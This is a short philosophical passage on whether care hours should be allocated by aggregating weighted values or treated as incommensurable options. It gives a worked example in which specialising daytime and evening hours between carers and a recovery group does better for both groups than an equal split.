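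Proponents of aggregation reply that even if the options are incommensurable, the hours must still be allocated. A system that stays at the default 70–30 split acts as if the carers' last hour were worth at least as much as another hour for the recovery group. A defender of incommensurability can answer that acting on a default is different from judging it best, and that admitting the options are unranked shows the council that it has a decision to make.

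The aggregator can add that people who avoid a common set of weights may miss options that are better for everyone. Suppose one office allocates the town's 50 daytime hours and another its 50 evening hours. A daytime hour is worth 2 to the carers and 1 to the recovery group, while an evening hour is worth 1 to the carers and 2 to the recovery group. If each office splits its hours equally, both groups get 25 × 2 + 25 × 1 = 75. If the carers got all the daytime hours and the recovery group all the evening hours, both would get 100. Anyone who gave the two groups the same positive weights in both offices would reject the equal split.

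A system that leaves options unranked can also find this improvement if it compares plans for all 100 hours together, because 100 for each group dominates 75 for each. But if a caseworker's illness cost the town 10 of those hours, dominance wouldn't determine which group should lose them.
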